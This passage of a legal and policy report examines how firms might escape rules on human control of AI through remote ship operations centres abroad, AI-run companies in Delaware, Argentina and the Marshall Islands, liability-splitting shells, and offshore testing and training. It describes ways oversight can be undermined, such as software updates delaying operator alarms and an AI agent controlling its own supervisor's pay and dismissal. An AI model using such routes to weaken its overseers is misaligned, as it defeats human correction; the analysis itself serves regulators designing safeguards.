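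B could send an inspector at any time, but it doesn't have a flag state's duties under the law of the sea, because the ship doesn't fly B's flag. Unless B has passed its own law on remote operations centres, the inspector may have no rule to enforce.

The company in C can weaken human control without anyone in B noticing. For example, an update might delay the alarm that calls the operator. Under the code, surveyors should test the ship again after such an important update, and the software should be open to audit. If the company refuses, A can withdraw the ship's certificate, which puts pressure on the owner to find another supplier. A can't search the company's offices. C can, but it isn't responsible for the ship or the centre.

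While the ship is only passing through D's waters, D can do little about the night shift. Article 21 of the law of the sea convention bars coastal states from imposing their own manning rules on passing foreign ships, except to give effect to generally accepted international standards. Lawyers could argue over whether a voluntary code counts as such a standard. At the IMO, one state reserved its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters, so that dispute may arise soon.

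D has much more power once the ship asks to enter port, because D has full sovereignty over its ports. It can demand the name of the master on duty and a limit on the number of ships per operator, and turn the ship away if it isn't satisfied. D can't question or arrest the master, who is in B, but it can hold the ship, which costs the owner money.

D's difficulty is proof, because nothing on an empty ship shows how many people are awake in an office in another country. The code calls for operators to keep logs for at least 30 days, detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including its remote operation. Operators should give these logs to the flag state and accident investigators on request. The clause doesn't mention port inspectors, but the drafters of the mandatory version could add them in a few words.

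### Proposals to repair the link

Lawyers have proposed several ways to close the gap between a flag state that has the duty and other states that have the power.

In *Is the Captain a Code?*, Bouyayachen proposes keeping the existing law but reinterpreting the "genuine link" it requires between a ship and its flag state. A flag state would have to show that it can supervise and audit the software that runs its ships. If it couldn't, that would count as initial evidence that it was failing to exercise effective jurisdiction. This approach would spare governments from negotiating a new treaty.

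Bouyayachen anticipates the objection that a flag state has no power over servers in another country. She replies that its duty covers the ship's digital systems wherever they are, just as states have a duty to prevent environmental harm across borders. This establishes a duty, but it doesn't give the flag state's auditors access to servers abroad. The flag state could still refuse to register a ship whose software supplier won't agree to audits, which is probably the proposal's most useful consequence.

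After the *Saiga* ruling, a flag state that failed the audit test would face little more than complaints. The test also measures control of software rather than human control. Bouyayachen writes that the law of state responsibility should "move beyond the search for a 'human in the loop'". A flag state with an excellent audit department could therefore pass even if the remote operations centre were empty. Many states would struggle even to do the audits. Delegates at the IMO warned that developing countries lack the technical staff to oversee autonomous ships. The registers that can afford the audits would probably hand them to recognised organisations, which shipowners pay.

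**Jurisdiction could go to the state where the remote operations centre is.** Stępień and Rivera León suggest basing jurisdiction on the centre's location or on where the company that owns it is registered. The centre's location is a much better test, because officials from B can enter the building, count the operators and prosecute the manager, whatever flags the ships fly. An owner can change the company's place of registration with paperwork, so using that test would bring back the problem of the ship register.

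But a centre can move too. It is harder to move than a flag, because it needs trained staff and reliable communications, though far easier to move than a port. The IMO code already allows one centre to hand command to another mid-voyage. If B tightened its rules, the operator could open a second centre in a more lenient state and transfer command of the ships to it each evening.

A related proposal would leave A formally responsible but let it delegate supervision to B, much as flag states delegate surveys to classification societies. Halog and Margat object that A's connection with the ship would then become a legal fiction. In a survey of 12 states by the Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, one government warned that such arrangements would reduce the flag state's duties to "notional rather than actual control". That description is fair, but it also fits many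 ships in open registries today. For human control, it matters more that B would have to accept a duty to inspect, which it doesn't have now.

The most modest form of shared enforcement is a treaty between A and B in which B lets A's inspectors into the centre. Halog and Margat point out that B could withdraw its consent at any time, which would break the treaty but still keep the inspectors out. A could then withdraw the ship's safety certificate and ask port states to hold the ship.

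Stępień and Rivera León also suggest a more ambitious version, which would give the power to enforce a rule to whichever state is best placed to do so. On the voyage above, B would deal with the night shift and D with a ship that ignored its orders. But when several states have the power to act, each may wait for another to do so, or they may give the operator conflicting instructions. Such a system would also require governments to rewrite the basic division of powers in the law of the sea, and they have not yet made even the safety code binding.

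Halog and Margat conclude that under present law a flag state may not register an autonomous ship whose control centre is in another country, because it couldn't control the ship effectively. A flag state that accepted this would have to require the centre to be on its own territory, much as Germany requires remote drivers to be in the country. Governments don't seem to be moving towards such a rule. Some states in the survey saw no obstacle to a foreign centre, and the IMO's Legal Committee has expressed general support for a model in which another government or a recognised organisation certifies the centre for the flag state.

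Combining an access agreement with pressure from ports looks like the most workable option. A would certify a centre in B only if B had agreed to inspections, and D would admit an uncrewed ship only if its centre was open to those inspections. B could still shut A's inspectors out, but its centres would then lose the ships they serve. Stępień and Rivera León leave port inspections out of their analysis, which may be why they are so pessimistic about enforcement. The scheme depends on enough ports applying the same condition, since an owner can send a ship elsewhere if only D insists on it.

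## Whether AI-run companies could escape human-control rules

In an AI-run company, an AI agent manages the business instead of a person. Founders who incorporate where the law allows this could escape Britain's requirement that companies have a human director, though not the EU's AI Act or German road law. But the rules that still apply can be harder to enforce, because a regulator who finds a breach may face a company with no human manager and hardly any assets.

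### Citizens, persons and companies

In October 2017 Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a robot built by the Hong Kong firm Hanson Robotics. The announcement came with no law on whether the robot could own property, sign a contract or appear in court. It brought publicity but changed nobody's legal duties, so rule-makers can ignore such gestures.

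Full legal personhood would be a much bigger step, because the AI system itself would have rights and duties. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission never proposed such a law. Full personhood could conflict directly with human control. Someone who switches off an AI agent today is at most interfering with property, but if the agent had rights, its lawyers could ask a court to stop them.

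Letting software run a company would achieve much of the practical effect of making the software a legal person, with far less legal change. A company is already a legal person that can own property, make contracts and sue. If the law lets software make all of a company's decisions, the software can use those powers.

### A company with nobody in it

In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that US law already allowed companies that nobody owned or ran. He relied on the limited liability company (LLC), whose members can arrange almost everything by private agreement. In his scheme, a person forms an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a certain program's output. The person then resigns. The company keeps its property and its power to make contracts, and the program controls how it uses them.

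The argument depends on whether an LLC can continue without members. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern read this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, doubted that courts would accept that reading. A legislature can settle the matter in one sentence by making dissolution mandatory once the last member is gone.

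Lynn LoPucki thought such fixes would fail. In *Algorithmic Entities*, a 2018 article in the Washington University Law Review, he accepted Bayern's argument and predicted that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to arrest helps most. He argued that governments would struggle to stop them because software can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, companies can move quickly from one state's law to another's, and governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. States also compete for incorporations, so a state that banned these companies would lose business to one that didn't.

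His point about ignorance has held up well. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a new federal duty to report their owners. Even a state that knows the names can't easily tell a director who makes decisions from one who signs whatever the software drafts. A rule requiring a human director therefore guarantees little more than a human signature, and founders who want to avoid human control may not need to go abroad.

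The argument from competition is less convincing. Like the ships in DeSombre's study, companies need others to do business with them, and banks, insurers and customers can insist on dealing with a responsible human. But a company's papers do not show whether a human or an AI runs it, so outside pressure on lenient company registers would probably be weaker than on ship registers.

### Where recognition of a foreign company ends

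LoPucki's concern about migration matters only if other states accept the companies that a lenient state creates, and they usually do. Under a US rule called the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a company, its managers and its owners, even if the company does all its business elsewhere. The rule exists because a company with offices in thirty states could hardly follow thirty sets of rules on who elects its board.

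The European Union has a similar principle for companies formed in its member states. In the 1990s a Danish couple set up a company called Centros in Britain, then a member state, and applied to register a branch in Denmark. Centros had never traded in Britain. The couple had formed it there to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement of 200,000 kroner, and the Danish authorities refused to register the branch. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled against Denmark, holding that choosing the member state with the least restrictive company law was not in itself an abuse of the freedom to set up business across the Union.

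The ruling appears to allow jurisdiction shopping, but with a limit that is important for human-control rules. The judges noted that the couple had avoided rules on forming companies, not rules on carrying on a particular trade or business. Denmark could still act against fraud. The American model statute is more explicit about this limit. A state may not refuse to register a foreign LLC just because its home law differs, but registration does not let the LLC do anything a local one may not.

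Suppose an AI-run company from a lenient state sells hiring software in France after the AI Act's duties begin. French courts might accept that an AI agent can validly sign the company's contracts. The company would still have to meet the Act's oversight duties, and if it used the software to choose its own staff, it would have to hire a person to oversee the software.

Recognition is also less certain for companies from outside the Union, which can't rely on the *Centros* ruling. Some European states judge such companies by where their managers actually run them. A court that applied this test to an AI-run company would have to decide where the AI agent manages it from, and could settle on a data centre that the company rents by the hour.

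### Delaware's draft

Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated, has a draft law for AI-run companies. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft House bill dated 2 June, would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Founders could form one only within a regulatory sandbox, a programme that lets firms test a product for a limited time while the state lifts some of its rules.

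The bill defines an AI agent as software that pursues set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". This agent is the company's manager. To make that possible, the bill extends the word "person" to include an AI agent, but only where that word refers to the manager.

Several clauses tie each AIC to a person or an ordinary company. Every AIC must have exactly one member, its owner, and dissolves if it has none, so Bayern's route is closed. The member must be a human being or an ordinary Delaware entity, and the sandbox accepts only entities as applicants. One AIC can't be the member of another. But the wording doesn't rule out an AIC owning an ordinary LLC that owns the AIC, so a state that copied the clause should also cover indirect ownership.

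An applicant must describe its test, the risks to outsiders and its plan for winding down. It must also swear that it has "the technical and operational ability to terminate" the agent when the test ends, or earlier if the state suspends it. A committee with ten voting members, including the attorney general and the chief justice, normally has 30 days to decide, and nobody can appeal the decision. The test may last up to 24 months. The company may deal only with other entities, not individual consumers, though an AIC that screened job applicants for a client would still affect individuals.

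The member has to be able to stop the agent but doesn't have to watch it, so none of this amounts to on-the-loop control. The strictest rule on human presence applies to the registered agent, the local firm that accepts legal papers for the company. That firm must have a human officer or manager generally present at its office during business hours. The member still has some reason to pay attention, because it owes the company a duty of care and becomes liable if it allows business that it should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

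The committee may exempt the applicant from Delaware statutes, regulations and licensing requirements, unless the agency in charge of a rule objects. It can't waive criminal law, consumer protection law or liability for civil damages, and it has no power over other jurisdictions' laws. But if Delaware passed its own human-control rule, the committee could waive it within the state.

Section 8012(c) matters most to foreign regulators because it lets the committee make agreements with them, as well as with other states and federal bodies. These agreements can allow Delaware's participants to operate elsewhere, or let Delaware admit firms that another jurisdiction has approved. The clause does not force a foreign regulator to sign. A regulator that signed without conditions would be admitting companies whose agents nobody has to supervise. It could instead ask for an equivalent standard of human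 control, as Germany asks for equivalent testing behind foreign car permits.

The draft also affects people who never signed anything. Section 81-104 applies Delaware law to the company's liability for injuries unless the usual choice-of-law rules require another law, but it makes no such exception for the member's own liability. US courts often use the law of the state of incorporation to decide whether a victim can collect from a company's owners, so the owners' protection from liability is the part of a lenient charter most likely to apply in other states. A person injured in Ohio, for example, might win under Ohio law and then find that Delaware law limits what they can collect.

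### Argentina's companies bill

Argentina's government sent Congress a broader proposal on 29 May 2026, as part of a new general companies law. According to *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026), AI agents could run a "non-human corporation" that signs contracts and holds assets, with or without human shareholders.

Article 14 of the government's draft text, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades*, defines an "automated company" as a company of any type that conducts its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for ordinary operation. Such a company must declare this in its statutes and put "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable, with its own assets, for harm its systems cause.

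An automated company still has at least one member, because Article 1 defines every company as one or more persons who commit contributions to a business. But that member can be another company, and Article 24 lets one single-member company be a member of another, so there could be several companies between the automated company and its nearest human owner. Article 14 itself does not require minimum capital, insurance or supervision of the system.

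The idea of optional shareholders better fits the bill's provisions on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are groups that keep their rules and votes on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Stanciuc reports that even a DAO would need a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the organisation's obligations at formation. That liability would let creditors pursue the promoter for those obligations, but it would not require anyone to supervise the software later.

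The bill met resistance in the Senate. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended it there in June and saw no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The governing bloc revived the committee debate on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). About a week later, the government retreated and added a requirement for a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026).

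That person may not have to be human. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) quotes the bloc's leader, Patricia Bullrich, as wanting "responsables físicos", or natural persons, but it also reports that the new wording would accept a legal person. Bullrich said the company's board should include at least a legal person competent to control the automated systems. On 20 August the bill was still in committee, with weeks of debate ahead.

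If the final text accepts any legal person as controller, an automated company could name another company, which might also be automated. "Person" in company law normally includes companies, so a legislator who wants a human at the end of the chain has to require one in the text. Germany's rule for driverless cars does this by requiring a "natural person".

A rival bill by the deputy Marcela Pagano, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación), would also recognise automated companies, but would require each to have at least one human compliance officer, domiciled in Argentina, who would answer for the system's lawful operation. If the post stayed vacant for more than 30 days, the company's managers, and any members who had tolerated the vacancy, would become personally liable for obligations that arose during the vacancy.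 Larger or riskier automated companies would have to buy insurance, and all automated companies would have to keep records that would let an investigator reconstruct important automated decisions.

Under Pagano's bill, a choice of foreign law has no effect if its purpose is to evade mandatory Argentine rules. The bill also keeps the current companies law's rule that treats a foreign company as local if its real seat or main business is in Argentina. The government's draft has no equivalent in its section on foreign companies. It recognises foreign companies under the law of the place where they were formed, though a company with regular business in Argentina must register a branch and appoint a representative, who may be a human or a company.

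| Text | Who must stand behind the company | Duty to watch the AI | When owners or managers can become liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware draft | One member and a human contact | None, but the member must be able to terminate the agent | Too little capital, fraud, wilful illegality, or business outside the stated purpose |
| Argentine government's draft, Article 14 | At least one member, which can be a company | None | Use of the company to break the law or frustrate others' rights |
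| Pagano's bill | A human officer domiciled in Argentina | None stated, but the officer answers for lawful operation | A long vacancy in the officer's post, fraud, hidden owners, or abuse of AI |

All three texts focus on who is accountable after the company acts. Even Pagano's officer has no express power to halt the system. A drafter who also wants human control has to add that power, along with access to the system and enough time to intervene.

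### The Marshall Islands and the states that ban AI personhood

The Marshall Islands already offers a company form for organisations that run partly on software. Its Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act of 2022 lets a DAO register as an LLC and use smart contracts (programs stored on a blockchain) to carry out its decisions. The DAO has members and needs a registered agent in the islands.

The legislators wrote this law for groups of people who vote and let a program execute the result. A typical smart contract follows fixed rules, such as paying out money once enough members have approved, whereas the agent in Delaware's draft makes its own decisions. But members could adopt a contract that carries out an AI model's decisions, and a registrar reading the filing might not notice. The Marshall Islands could therefore host AI-run companies without its legislators ever deciding to allow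 them. This makes it a better illustration of LoPucki's warning than Delaware or Argentina.

Some American states, by contrast, have barred AI from legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The laws group AI with animals, inanimate objects and natural features such as rivers, which suggests that legislators were thinking at least as much about campaigns to give rights to nature as about business.

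These bans would probably do little against an AI-run company. The legal person in Delaware's draft is the company, and Idaho recognises companies. An Idaho court could hold that the AI agent has no rights of its own and still enforce a contract that the company made through it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 goes further and would also bar AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers. But under the internal affairs doctrine, Delaware's rules on managers would still govern a Delaware company operating in Ohio. Ohio could protect itself better by requiring human control of particular activities within the state, regardless of who carries them out or where they incorporated.

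### One business or a hundred companies

A human-control rule needs a penalty that the company wants to avoid, and limited liability can shrink that penalty to almost nothing. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyses this problem in a paper that the legal scholar Lawrence Solum recommended on his blog (Solum 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*). Zucca observes that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business into many companies, each with little capital.

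The numbers below are invented for illustration. One owner keeps 5 million in a single firm. Another runs the same business through 100 firms with 50,000 each. In the first case, one operation injures someone who has a valid claim for 2 million. In the second, a defect in the AI model that all the operations share causes 200,000 of harm in each, or 20 million in total.

| What happens | One firm with 5 million | 100 firms with 50,000 each |
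|---|---|---|
| One claim for 2 million | The victim receives 2 million | The victim receives 50,000 and loses 1.95 million |
| 100 claims for 200,000 | Victims receive 5 million and lose 15 million | Victims receive 5 million and lose 15 million |

Splitting the business protects the owner against the single large claim because 99 of the firms had nothing to do with the accident. It makes no difference when the firms share a defect, because every firm is liable and even the whole business is too small to pay the claims.

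The split also removes the owner's reason to pay for human control. Suppose a supervisor who watches all the operations costs 100,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of the 2 million accident from 10% to 2%. The expected harm falls by 160,000 a year (8% of 2 million), which is more than the supervisor costs. The owner of the single firm would bear that harm, so they should hire the supervisor. The owner of the hundred firms risks only 50,000 in the same accident, so the supervisor would save them only 4,000 a year (8% of 50,000), much less than the supervisor costs.

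Requiring each company to hold a minimum amount of capital is a poor remedy. To cover the 2 million claim, each of the hundred firms would need 2 million, or 200 million in all, forty times what the business owns. A lower minimum leaves most of the claim unpaid. Zucca proposes adding up liability across companies under common control, so that the victim could collect the full 2 million from the hundred firms together.

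Delaware's draft partly addresses this problem. It would require a company to hold a minimum sum set by the secretary of state and "sufficient capital for the businesses" in which it engages. A member whose company falls short can lose liability protection. The committee would see each application and could refuse one from an owner who already has many companies. But the draft doesn't combine liability across companies with the same owner. Pagano's bill would require a group to register its whole structure and the human at its head, which a court would need to know before it could combine the companies' liabilities.

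Pooling the assets of firms under common control does not solve the problem of a shared defect. In the example, even one firm with all the assets left 15 million unpaid, and the hundred firms might belong to a hundred unrelated customers of one AI developer. Zucca argues that the developer should be liable for defects in its model and hold capital to pay for them. To have the right incentive, the developer would need to bear nearly all of the loss that the firms using the model can't pay. If nobody can observe how much work it puts into safety, it would need to bear the full harm. For comparison, a rule made for a different purpose requires a lender that bundles loans and sells them to investors to keep at least 5% of the risk.

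The usual capital rules for insurers wouldn't give developers that incentive. They require enough capital to survive all but one year in 200. A shared failure expected once in 500 years is too rare to affect the requirement, so a developer would get no credit for making it rarer. Zucca's results come from an economic model rather than observed firms, but the point about splitting depends only on arithmetic and the ordinary rules of limited liability.

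### Whether a visible company is better than none

Supporters of a special company form can argue that it gives victims someone to sue. Businesses already use AI agents, and a person harmed by one may struggle to find out who ran it. Under Delaware's draft, the company's name would include "AIC", and the company would have to disclose who is behind it before any dealings. The member would have to keep the company's records, including what the agent received and produced, for at least two years after the test.

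Many legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended, which is hard to show when no human made the decision. Under the draft, Delaware would presume that the agent knew whatever it could derive from its training and abilities, and that it intended the consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. These presumptions would help victims even if a state adopted them without the rest of the bill, and a legislature could apply them to ordinary companies that use AI agents.

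The Delaware form is optional. An owner who wants to avoid attention can form an ordinary LLC and do whatever an AI agent recommends, without a committee, minimum capital or a label. The owners who apply to Delaware will mostly be those who want its exemptions and its limit on their liability. Even if a company is easy to identify, it could not pay a large judgment with $50,000 in the bank. A lawsuit would also come after the harm that an approval requirement or stop button is meant to prevent.

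It is therefore safer for human-control rules not to define who must comply by company form. The rules can place the duty on whoever supplies or uses the system, require a named human to carry it out, and extend liability to everyone who controls the company. Such rules would treat an AIC, a DAO and a family firm alike, so a founder would gain nothing by switching from one form to another.

An AI-run company could obey a rule requiring human supervision to the letter and still undermine human control. The company would hire its own supervisor, and the AI agent managing it would set that person's pay and decide whether to keep them. A supervisor who halted the system too often could lose their job. Existing rules rarely address this because they assume that people run the employer. Drafters can fix it by letting only a human owner or an outside body appoint the supervisor, set their pay and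 dismiss them.

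## Whether firms would move tests, operators or computing abroad

A firm that moves abroad to escape a human-control rule may lose its customers in the market it leaves, so firms with large sales in a strict market will rarely leave it. They have been more willing to move parts of their business that customers don't see, such as road tests, remote staff and the computers that train AI models. Escaping human supervision was not clearly the main purpose in any known case. The cases therefore show what firms can move, but are only weak evidence of how many would do it to avoid paying supervisors.

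### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without the testing permit that California required. The permit cost $150 (The Daily Beast, 2017). Uber argued that it didn't need one because a person in each car watched the system at all times, so the cars did not meet the state's definition of autonomous vehicles (Fortune, 2016). California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registration of all 16 cars, and on 22 December Uber sent them to Arizona by truck.

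Arizona required only ordinary car registration for self-driving tests. Its governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed Uber and criticised California's "burdensome" laws, according to CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016). In a press release that Voice Media Group later quoted, the state's transport department said the lack of special permits helped make Arizona "an ideal place" for such tests.

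By moving its tests out of California, Uber avoided the state's permit and the duties that came with it. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, these duties included testing in controlled conditions first, reporting crashes, and reporting each year how often the self-driving system disengaged. Moving did not save Uber any supervisors' wages, because California required one trained person in each test car and Uber had planned to use two.

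The permit dispute may not have been the only reason for the move. Uber had worked with the University of Arizona on mapping since 2015 and already had a self-driving programme in the state, so Fortune could not tell whether the company was reacting to California or following an existing plan. Uber also soon returned to California, where by March 2017 it had a permit for two cars and 48 backup drivers, as the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported. A year later San Francisco was one of its five test locations.

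### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as other things, including a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict where she was going. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system to delay braking for one second at that point, in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the driver to take over. The system did not alert the driver during that second. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, because Volvo's radar might have interfered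 with Uber's.

The driver had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. Video showed that she had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

The investigators named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. They said Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and failure to guard against complacency contributed. So did the pedestrian's impairment by drugs and "insufficient oversight" by Arizona's transport department. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

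The evidence that jurisdiction shopping led to the death is weak. California's permit also required only one person in the car, so Uber could have made the same staffing cut there. The DMV would have reviewed Uber's application and might have asked how the company trained and checked its drivers, but nobody can know whether that would have kept the driver off the phone.

### What Arizona did next

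Eight days after the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's tests in Arizona. The state did not change its rules for other developers, and in November 2019, when the NTSB reported, they could still test there exactly as Uber had. An order Ducey signed 17 days before the crash required firms running cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement, but the transport department had no process for checking whether the statement was true.

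The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to submit an application before testing, including a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and that a group of experts evaluate the applications. Instead, the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2813* (2021) put the state's existing approach into law. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, a company that wants to run cars without a human driver submits a written statement and a plan for interacting with the police. The Arizona Legislature's *Ariz. Rev. Stat. § 28-9707* (2021) bars state traffic laws from requiring a human driver in a fully autonomous vehicle that complies with these rules. 12News reported that companies did not have to tell the state how often their cars failed and that a state committee on self-driving cars had met only once, in 2016.

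Arizona still treats its rules as a selling point. Slides from Arizona DOT (2025), the state's transport department, list the "regulatory environment" among Arizona's attractions, along with its climate, infrastructure and proving grounds. The Goldwater Institute, which campaigns for light regulation, credits the rules with making Arizona a national leader in autonomous vehicles.

Companies did not leave stricter states, however. California had approved 62 permits for testing with a driver by January 2019, although a permit doesn't show how much a company tested. Pennsylvania wrote testing guidance after the crash and made its permit voluntary, but all six developers testing there obtained one. State officials told the NTSB that companies valued the permit as a stamp of approval. Uber, one of the six, resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018 with two people in each car and a top speed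 of 25 miles per hour.

### Where driverless cars operate now

Most of the cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, are in California, even though states like Arizona have lighter rules. This suggests that light rules have not decided where driverless cars go. The table totals, by state, the city figures that *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) took from Bloomberg at the start of September 2026.

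| State | Cities | Waymo cars |
|---|---|---|
| California | San Francisco, Los Angeles, San Diego | More than 2,100 |
| Arizona | Phoenix | More than 500 |
| Texas | Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio | More than 450 |
| Florida | Miami, Orlando, Tampa | More than 250 |
| Georgia | Atlanta | More than 200 |
| Tennessee | Nashville | More than 100 |
| Colorado | Denver | Dozens |

California has about 55% of Waymo's fleet of at least 3,800 cars. Waymo's service area in Phoenix is slightly larger than the one around San Francisco but has fewer than half as many cars, probably because demand is higher in the San Francisco Bay Area, where passengers take 1.4 million rides a month. Waymo has since opened in Las Vegas, according to Herger's *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (2026). In October it also added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas, three of them in California,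 as Lambert reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

Rules that require a human driver do help explain where robotaxis don't operate. New York State has not legalised commercial robotaxis without a driver, and Waymo does not carry passengers in New York City, the largest taxi market in the country. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, blames opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. Waymo can't avoid New York's rules by operating from New Jersey, because the passengers want to travel in New York. A state that requires a driver can therefore keep driverless taxis out. In states that allow driverless cars, the size of the market seems to matter more to Waymo than how strict the permit rules are.

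In November 2026 the California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars drove into work zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, according to Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026). It could have kept its freeway service in Arizona. Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reported that a company spokesperson called the restriction temporary. The restriction in Waymo's largest market led it to be more careful in the others, perhaps because it was worried about the fault itself or about what regulators elsewhere would do next.

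### Remote staff in other countries

Waymo has to run its cars where its passengers are, but its remote assistance staff can work in other countries. At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Senator Ed Markey that some of these staff worked in the Philippines. In a later letter to Markey, Waymo said about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Roughly half of the assistants were abroad.

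When a car encounters a confusing situation, such as a blocked lane, it can send these workers a question, and they answer or suggest a route. The car's own system keeps control of the driving, including the steering, and can reject the suggestion. Their work is more like that of Germany's technical supervisors than that of its remote drivers, and only the remote drivers have to be in Germany.

Waymo did not need to break or avoid a human-control rule to use assistants in the Philippines, since federal law did not require them to be in the United States. Lower wages and round-the-clock staffing are the obvious reasons for the arrangement. The case shows that a firm can keep its human supervisors in a different country from its machines without losing customers. It also creates the same problem as a ship's control centre abroad, because California's inspectors cannot walk into an office in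 the Philippines, even though the state can take a Waymo car off the road.

A rule-maker concerned about this could require operators to be in the country, as Germany does for remote driving, and accept the higher wage bill. A cheaper alternative, suggested earlier for ships, is to make the permit depend on inspectors' access to the foreign office.

### Training models in foreign data centres

Computing has moved further. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and some Chinese firms have responded by using the chips in other countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a data centre there, where the engineers could train a model and take the results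 home. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their latest models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

Renting computing power abroad was generally lawful at the time, so this was mostly avoidance. It shows that even large training runs can move abroad while the company, its engineers and its customers stay where they are. Moving the data was awkward only because someone had to carry it by plane.

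Some Chinese firms moved computing abroad to get chips that they could not buy at home, and without those chips their models would have been weaker. That does not show that firms would move computing to escape human oversight. A human-control rule would usually raise a firm's wage bill, which is a much smaller problem than having too few chips.

Moving computing abroad would also do little to help firms escape most existing rules. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats a hiring tool sold in Europe the same whether its developer trained it in Germany or Malaysia. A rule about training itself would be much easier to avoid. If a state required a person to approve each stage of a training run within its borders, a developer could rent servers in a neighboring state and still sell the same model in the first. To prevent this, the rule needs to cover models sold in the state wherever they were trained,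 or apply to the companies that supply the chips and computing.

### The argument over regulatory flight

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, an essay for the legal website Lawfare, argues that AI will be harder to keep within a jurisdiction than ships. Ships are huge and easy to track, yet their owners have built a worldwide system for choosing lenient law. Software and data move almost instantly and are hard to find or seize, so he expects governments to have less success regulating them. He also expects competition within countries, as American states already compete for companies and trusts.

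Nussbaum imagines a firm that wants to generate false election stories for a political party in a neighbouring country. A holding company in Bermuda licenses a model from Ireland and runs it in a Brazilian data centre, and the profits go to Guernsey. This arrangement would slow an investigation. But the comparison with ships leaves out the power of the customer's state to apply its own law to the service, as the EU does. In Nussbaum's example, the political party buying the stories also has an office, officers and a bank account within the authorities' reach.

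Nussbaum's argument applies better to firms that hide than to firms that sell openly. He compares offshore AI with money laundering, where the aim is secrecy, but a company that sells recruitment software to large European employers has to tell them who it is, sign contracts and answer questions from their lawyers. Nussbaum noted that the best systems in 2023 belonged to large firms with much to lose. Rule-makers should worry most about the less careful operators to whom he predicted smaller models would spread.

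Some writers would welcome firms moving abroad. A July 2025 article published by Human Progress recommends "flags of convenience" for AI and names Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as good places for startups. It argues that governments should compete for AI firms as restaurants compete for customers, and warns that American licensing could make the country's AI industry decline like its merchant fleet, whose share of world capacity fell from half in the 1950s to 0.57%.

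That fall is evidence that businesses will abandon an expensive flag. But foreign-flagged ships still carry cargo to American ports, so the United States kept the trade even though it lost the registrations. The article lists mostly low taxes, quick incorporation, research grants and good infrastructure as attractions. It doesn't identify a human-control rule that a firm would escape by moving to any of the four countries. Estonia is an especially odd choice for that purpose because it is in the EU, where the AI Act applies.

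AI companies have sometimes warned that they might leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could withdraw from the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which legislators were still negotiating. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later opened offices in several European cities. Companies can make such threats during negotiations without having to act on them, so lawmakers should not treat them as forecasts.

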